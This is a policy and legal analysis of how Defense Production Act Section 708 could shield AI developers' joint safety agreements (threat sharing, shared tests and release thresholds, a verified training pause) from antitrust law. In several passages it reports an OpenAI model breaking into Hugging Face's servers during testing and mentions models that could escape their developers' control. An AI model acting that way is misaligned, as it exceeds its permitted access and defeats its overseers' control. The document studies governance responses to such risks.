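The companies' main reply would be that nobody has to join. The rule in *West Virginia* would have imposed obligations on power companies, whereas Section 708 gives willing companies a defense. Congress also expressly authorized these agreements and didn't limit them to particular industries, so the President would be using a power the statute clearly grants, even if for a new product.

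But a voluntary agreement also affects people who never agreed to it. Customers could lose access to better models, and the defense would defeat antitrust claims they might otherwise have won. The agreement would also look less voluntary if officials had threatened companies that stayed out. A court would be more likely to apply the doctrine to a year-long limit on all frontier training than to shared tests for biological weapons knowledge.

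The national security purpose would help the companies, but a court might still apply the major questions doctrine. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not let the President impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, so how strictly the Court will apply it to emergency powers is still uncertain.

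### If the definition expires before Section 708

On September 2, President Trump signed a law extending the Act to December 11, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Act's definition of national defense therefore did not lapse after September 30 and was still in force in early December.

If Congress lets the new expiration date pass, the definition of "national defense" will expire but Section 708 will remain in force. Section 708 has its own definitions of "antitrust laws" and "plan of action", but not of "national defense".

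A judge could then give the term its ordinary meaning. Defense against a foreign state's cyberattack would still qualify, and defense against a terrorist's biological weapon probably would too. Preventing an accidental failure of an American company's model would be a harder case, because people don't usually describe preventing industrial accidents as national defense.

The government would argue that the expired definition still shows what Congress meant. Congress last amended Section 708 and the definition in the 2009 reauthorization, and it presumably expected the term to mean the same thing in both. It also deliberately kept Section 708 in force, and it would have gained little by preserving the procedure while leaving its purpose undefined.

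This is a good argument, but a plaintiff would reply that Congress chose to let the definition expire and that judges shouldn't restore it. Companies with a choice would be wise to finish an AI agreement while the definition was in force, or to base it on dangers that count as defense under any definition.

The Act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Energy Department held its public meeting on the nuclear fuel agreement during the second lapse, so officials evidently believed they could still use Section 708 on its own. Nobody seems to have challenged the agreement on that ground, so the officials' belief is only modest evidence that a court would agree.

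### What the DPA Modernization Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill that a House committee approved in April, would leave the direct-threat finding and the purpose clause alone. It would make several other changes that could affect an AI agreement:

| | Current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of national defense | Does not mention public health | Adds preparing for and responding to public health emergencies |
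| Wait before a delegate contacts companies | At least ten days after consulting the antitrust agencies | No fixed wait, but the delegate must still consult them first |
| Meetings to develop an agreement | The statute requires antitrust officials, public notice and a transcript | The statute no longer requires them, and agency rules decide |
| Lawsuits against actions under the Act | Usually begin in a district court | Only in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
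| Expiry date of the definition | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |

The public health language would make it easier to justify an agreement about biological risks, because officials could cite an engineered pandemic without having to show that a terrorist had caused it. The Congressional Research Service observes that this change would extend the definition beyond its military, homeland security and natural disaster context. The change would do little to support an agreement about cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

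The bill would make development meetings faster to arrange but could make the resulting agreement less trustworthy. Many of the safeguards that Congress would remove from the statute are also in FEMA's existing rules, and those would remain until FEMA changed its rules. An agency that wrote new rules for AI might leave these safeguards out. The sponsor and the Attorney General would still have to approve the final agreement, but the public might have less chance to learn how the companies reached it.

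The rule on lawsuits could create disputes over which court hears antitrust cases, because it applies to any civil action "challenging an action taken under this Act". A suit against the Commerce Department for approving an AI agreement would clearly go to the D.C. Circuit. If customers sued the companies for carrying out the agreement, the companies might argue that this suit belonged there too. Congress can't intend that, since appeals courts don't hold jury trials, but clearer wording would prevent the argument.

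Two of the bill's changes would have made the earlier uses of the Act on AI harder. One would limit Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, so the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic would have required one of those. The other would remove the words "or appropriate, in his discretion" from the power to collect information, which would make a reporting rule like Biden's easier to challenge. Neither change would apply to voluntary agreements.

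The bill names AI only as one of several fields that a new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology would consider. The subcommittee would study how new technology affects defense and how agencies and industry could use it to become more efficient. Officials could discuss AI risks there, but creating it wouldn't add AI safety to the definition of national defense or give companies any new antitrust protection.

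Supporters have also looked for another way to pass these changes. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June contained much of the bill's language and was apparently meant for the annual defense bill. Representative Palmer of Alabama proposed only an extension to September 30, 2031. Neither amendment appears to have become law.

None of these extensions would fix the mismatch between Section 708, which is permanent, and the definition of "national defense," which expires. The DPA Modernization Act and Palmer's amendment would both let the definition expire again in 2031, when an AI agreement approved in 2027 could still be in effect. Congress could prevent this by adding the definitions to the short list of sections that don't expire.

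## Three possible AI safety agreements tested against Section 708

Suppose four American developers of frontier AI want to cooperate on safety, and a federal official is willing to sponsor them. They might share warnings about threats (agreement A), adopt common tests and release thresholds (agreement B), or jointly stop work on dangerous models (agreement C). Each agreement would rely on critical infrastructure and homeland security, the parts of the national defense definition that suit AI best.

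The Attorney General could approve an agreement only if the companies could not reasonably achieve its purpose in a way that harmed competition less. Possible alternatives include acting separately or asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department can answer that it doesn't presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests that fear of the last answer may be why AI labs had not asked for a letter by 2025, since they would have shown their plans to antitrust enforcers and gained nothing.

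### Agreement A: sharing threats

AI companies have a reason to share information about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers, copying some of the rival's abilities. Chinese labs have done this to American models on an industrial scale, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Each company sees only part of the evidence. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

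The Secretary of Homeland Security would be a plausible sponsor, because the department protects critical infrastructure and FEMA already has rules for voluntary agreements. The agreement's purpose would be to give developers and the government early warning of attempts to steal AI models or use them against critical infrastructure.

The plan of action would allow companies to share details of suspicious accounts, the networks behind them and their patterns of use. Companies could also report dangerous capabilities and accidents, such as when an OpenAI model recently broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. The plan would forbid companies from discussing prices, release dates and ordinary customers. Each company would decide for itself whether to block an account, because if all four mistakenly agreed to block a customer, that customer would lose access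 to every leading model and could sue them for a group boycott.

The Attorney General would have trouble finding that the companies needed this agreement. In a 2000 letter, the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to share information about cyberattacks. A similar letter might be enough for AI companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the antitrust agencies for general guidance on AI safety and security work, and Burnham (2026), a China analyst, asked for a new opinion on distillation.

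Companies could also report threats separately to the government. A June 2026 executive order, described in another Just Security article, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. If officials collected the companies' reports and sent out warnings, the companies would not have to agree on anything. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that some of them were already working together on safety in September without Section 708.

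Agreement A is easiest to justify during an attack, when engineers at four companies may need to compare evidence within hours. The Attorney General could reasonably approve a plan for such emergencies. Routine warnings could go through the clearinghouse.

### Agreement B: common tests and release thresholds

The Commerce Department would be the natural sponsor of common tests because it includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office. CAISI has agreements to test models from all five major labs before release, according to Tech Jack Solutions, citing CNBC. The Commerce Secretary would have to be the formal sponsor, since CAISI's director doesn't need Senate confirmation.

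The agreement's purpose would be to keep a model off the market until its safeguards passed common tests, if the model could help someone attack critical infrastructure or make a biological weapon.

Under the plan, each developer would give CAISI a new model 60 days before release. CAISI might test whether the model could take control of a simulated water plant in more than one of 20 attempts. If it could, the developer would withhold it until safeguards brought the success rate below that threshold. CAISI would give each developer only its own results. The plan would bar developers from discussing release dates, features or prices, or withholding a model that had passed.

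The Attorney General would probably find that the companies could share tests without Section 708. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that courts should ordinarily judge coordination on safety testing under the rule of reason. Felstead also thinks the National Cooperative Research and Production Act would probably cover jointly designing tests.

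Release thresholds are harder for companies to adopt separately, because a company that withholds a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Early government access has the same problem. The June order asked for up to 30 days of access, and a company that offered 60 on its own would fall a month behind rivals that offered 30.

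CAISI could still publish thresholds and let each company decide whether to adopt them. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government was already negotiating voluntary release standards in July. The Attorney General might reasonably ask the companies to try voluntary adoption first. If they refused to adopt the thresholds, or abandoned them once a rival did, the sponsor would have good evidence that they needed an agreement.

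### Agreement C: a verified pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a detailed scheme for a coordinated pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps, as Felstead describes it:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models.
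4. Researchers investigate the capability, and developers add safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only if they meet certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because they have made no agreement |
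| Pausing agreement | They have a contract with one another | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each has a separate contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops its rivals' work |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation requires it | None for obeying the requirement |

Agreement C would combine a pausing agreement with a mutual auditor. The Commerce Secretary would sponsor it, preferably after the President had made the direct-threat finding. Its purpose would be to protect critical infrastructure by stopping work on models that can attack it or escape their developers' control. Work would stop until effective safeguards exist.

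According to Felstead, Anthropic has said a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Under agreement C, the auditor would report a failed test to Commerce, and a Commerce official would decide whether to start a pause of up to 90 days. During a pause, the four companies would stop training models that scored similarly on the same test. They could keep working on safeguards and share what they learned.

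The plan would forbid the companies to use the pause to raise prices, withdraw older models that had passed, or hold back models that posed no comparable danger. It would also forbid them to agree on who would release a model first when the pause ended, because four companies with new models ready at the same time might be tempted to take turns releasing them.

Agreement C would harm competition the most, but its purpose would also be the hardest for the companies to achieve separately, since a lab that pauses alone falls behind. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

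A business review letter would be a poor substitute for approval under Section 708. The Justice Department would have to say that it did not intend to challenge an agreement among competitors to limit output, which it normally treats as a serious offense. The letter also would not stop private suits like *Buist*. A law requiring pauses would avoid the antitrust problem, but the Attorney General could not reasonably rely on that alternative until Congress passed it.

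The Attorney General should still ask whether agreement B would be enough, since it would keep dangerous models off the market without stopping their development. The best argument that it would not be enough is that some models are dangerous before release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's servers was still being evaluated, and a thief could steal a model that its developer never intended to sell. The Attorney General could therefore approve a pause in training for models that failed a test for these dangers. A slowdown of all frontier models would be much harder to approve, because a narrower agreement could address the same dangers.

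### A calendar for the pause

The law would let officials approve agreement C quickly. If Commerce adopted FEMA's existing rules, the only fixed waiting periods would be the ten days before officials contact the companies and the seven days' notice of a development meeting. The calendar below is based on that assumption and counts from the President's finding. The other two columns show how long the same stages took for pandemic supplies and nuclear fuel, counting from the President's order.

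| Stage | Legal minimum, in days | Pandemic supplies | Nuclear fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first public meeting | 17 | 55 | 153 |
| Meeting to Attorney General's finding | No minimum | 71 | 50 |
| Finding to publication | No minimum | 17 | 7 |
| Publication to first plan of action | No minimum | 113 | 125 |
| Total | 17 | 256 | 335 |

Officials would need 225 days if they matched the faster of the two projects at each stage, or 366 days if they matched the slower one. If the President made the finding on January 4, 2027, the companies could have an approved plan between August 17, 2027 and January 5, 2028.

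If Commerce wrote its own rules, the first meeting could not happen before day 30, or day 60 if the department took comments on them first. A pause would also be more controversial than sharing out masks or planning fuel supplies, so 225 days is probably optimistic.

AI would keep advancing while officials worked. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an AI evaluation group, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow about 3.6-fold in 225 days. A test that seemed hard at the first meeting might be trivial by the time the plan took effect, so the plan should include a way for Commerce to update the tests without seeking approval for a new plan each time.

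Once the plan was in force, the companies could start a pause within a day or two, because public notice of a closed meeting can come afterward.

### An administration that doesn't want an agreement

The companies cannot begin the process themselves, and the administration has shown little sympathy for their request for an exemption. It called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase suggests that the companies want protection from competitors.

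Still, officials who dislike an exemption that companies can use on their own might accept a government-run agreement. This administration has already used Section 708 for nuclear fuel and wants to use it for munitions. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said he was open to "creative solutions" for AI but would crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The next day, he signed the findings that cleared the nuclear fuel plans.

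This reply works best for agreement A. The administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, and such an agreement would serve its goal of staying ahead of China. The reply also partly works for agreement B. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the White House accord left open the possibility of turning its voluntary steps into law. But President Trump also praised the companies for "self-policing", and he shows no sign of wanting a pause. Agreement C would probably have to wait for a serious accident or another president.

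### Open meetings and secret models

Section 708 normally lets the public attend meetings and read the transcripts. That would be dangerous if engineers were discussing how a model had broken into a power company's network. Rivals could also learn a lot about an unreleased model from its test results.

The sponsor could close such meetings, but keeping the records secret afterward could be harder. A warning that a public model can help someone grow a dangerous virus might be neither classified nor a trade secret, even if publishing it would be dangerous.

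For agreement A, companies could use a 2002 law that protects information they voluntarily give Homeland Security about the security of critical infrastructure. Commerce could classify the most dangerous test details under agreements B and C, if those details met the legal standard for classification. It could also keep secrets out of the meetings by collecting raw results from each company and telling the others only that a model had failed. The public could still read the thresholds, the rules for a pause and the names of the participants.

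### Developers left outside

Participants must be reasonably representative of their industry or the relevant part of it. Four large developers would not represent everyone who builds AI. The Frontier Model Forum already has this problem, since its members include neither SpaceXAI nor any startup, according to Just Security.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are an even greater difficulty. Once such a model is public, its developer can't recall it or reliably stop people from removing its safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. If open-weight developers kept working through a 90-day pause, they could close about two-fifths to three-quarters of that gap.

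Sponsors could define the relevant part of the industry as companies that train models above a certain level of capability, and admit any company that reached it. The agreement would not hold back smaller developers, who could keep selling models below that level and might gain customers.

A pause would also slow any outsiders that improve partly by distilling the leaders' newest models, because they would have less to copy while the leaders withheld those models. Outsiders could still make their own discoveries, so the four companies could delay a dangerous capability but not prevent it. For agreement C, the delay would be worthwhile only if someone used it to fix the systems that the model could attack.

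### Foreign developers and competition authorities

Anthropic's conditions for a pause included that well-resourced labs in several countries also stop, and that each be able to verify that the others had. Section 708 can't bring a Chinese developer into the agreement. Foreign competition authorities could also investigate the American participants, because the defense doesn't apply under foreign law.

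But those authorities have their own approval procedures. In April 2020, the European Commission sent a trade association a letter approving a plan by drug makers to cooperate on shortages of hospital medicines. Australia's competition authority can authorize an agreement if its public benefit outweighs the harm to competition. The four companies could approach both authorities while Commerce was drafting the American agreement. A narrow pause with an independent auditor would have a better chance of approval than a general slowdown, but neither authority would have to approve it.

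The plan could address competition from Chinese developers by ending a pause automatically if an outside company released a comparable model. This would limit the participants' commercial risk to a delay of at most a few months, but it would also let the least cautious developer decide when the pause ended. Foreign participation matters less for agreements A and B, because a warning about an attack is useful even if a Chinese lab never sees it, and an American company's safeguards still protect people from misuse of its own models.

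### Government pressure on the companies

A sponsor would know which models had failed which tests and could end the companies' antitrust protection at any time. It could use that power to demand something unrelated to safety, such as fewer limits on military use. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February shows this is a realistic worry. The government also put export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days in 2026. Commerce administers most export controls and is the likely sponsor of agreements B and C.

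*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's framework for reviewing frontier models is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

That secrecy is a reason to prefer Section 708. The government already has leverage over AI companies, and a public agreement would make that leverage easier to see. Antitrust officials would attend the development meetings, Congress would receive the agreement and regular reports, and a company could leave the agreement. The plan could also forbid Commerce from using test results in decisions about contracts or exports. These safeguards would help against quiet pressure during a meeting, but less against an open threat, because the plan could not take away the government's other powers.

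### Checking whether everyone has stopped

The sponsor would need to establish whether a model was dangerous and whether its developer had really stopped work, and both are difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even cyber and biological capabilities. The institute was criticizing a proposal for CAISI to develop the tests later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

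Commerce would have to check the companies' claims, because their antitrust defense depends on active supervision. But it could supervise a limited agreement without a perfect measure of danger. It could start with tests that have a clear result, such as whether a model can break into a simulated power plant, and keep some tests secret so that developers couldn't train for them. Training a frontier model usually takes thousands of chips for weeks, so auditors could check computing records, electricity use and access to data centers. Employees could report violations, and rivals would have a strong incentive to report them too. Small experiments would be much easier to hide, so a pause on large training runs is more realistic than one on all research.

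Section 708 also gives companies a reason not to cheat, because a company that secretly kept training might lose its own antitrust defense for joining the pause and owe treble damages on the whole group's sales.

### The three agreements against the statute

| Requirement | A: Sharing threats | B: Tests and thresholds | C: Verified pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-threat finding | Easy to support, since companies already face theft and attacks | Easy to support if tests show that current models can help attackers | Needs strong evidence and preferably the President's own finding |
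| Help for the national defense | Clear for attacks on critical infrastructure | Clear if thresholds address attacks or biological weapons | Arguable for models that fail such tests, weak for a general slowdown |
| Senate-confirmed sponsor | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Published rules | FEMA's, with gaps filled from the statute | FEMA's, or new rules from Commerce | FEMA's, or new rules from Commerce |
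| Development meetings | Mostly closed | Open on thresholds, closed on sensitive tests | Open on the rules for a pause, closed on sensitive tests |
| Sponsor's certification of necessity | Plausible for attacks in progress | Plausible if separate commitments fail | Plausible only if blocking release is not enough |
| Attorney General's finding | Doubtful for routine warnings, plausible for emergencies | Unlikely for tests alone, plausible for thresholds | Plausible for a narrow pause, unlikely for a general slowdown |
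| Representative participants | Should include smaller developers | Any developer above a set capability level | The same, but outsiders could undermine the pause |
| Active supervision | Fairly easy, if officials join the exchanges | Feasible if CAISI runs the tests | Difficult, because officials must check training as well as models |
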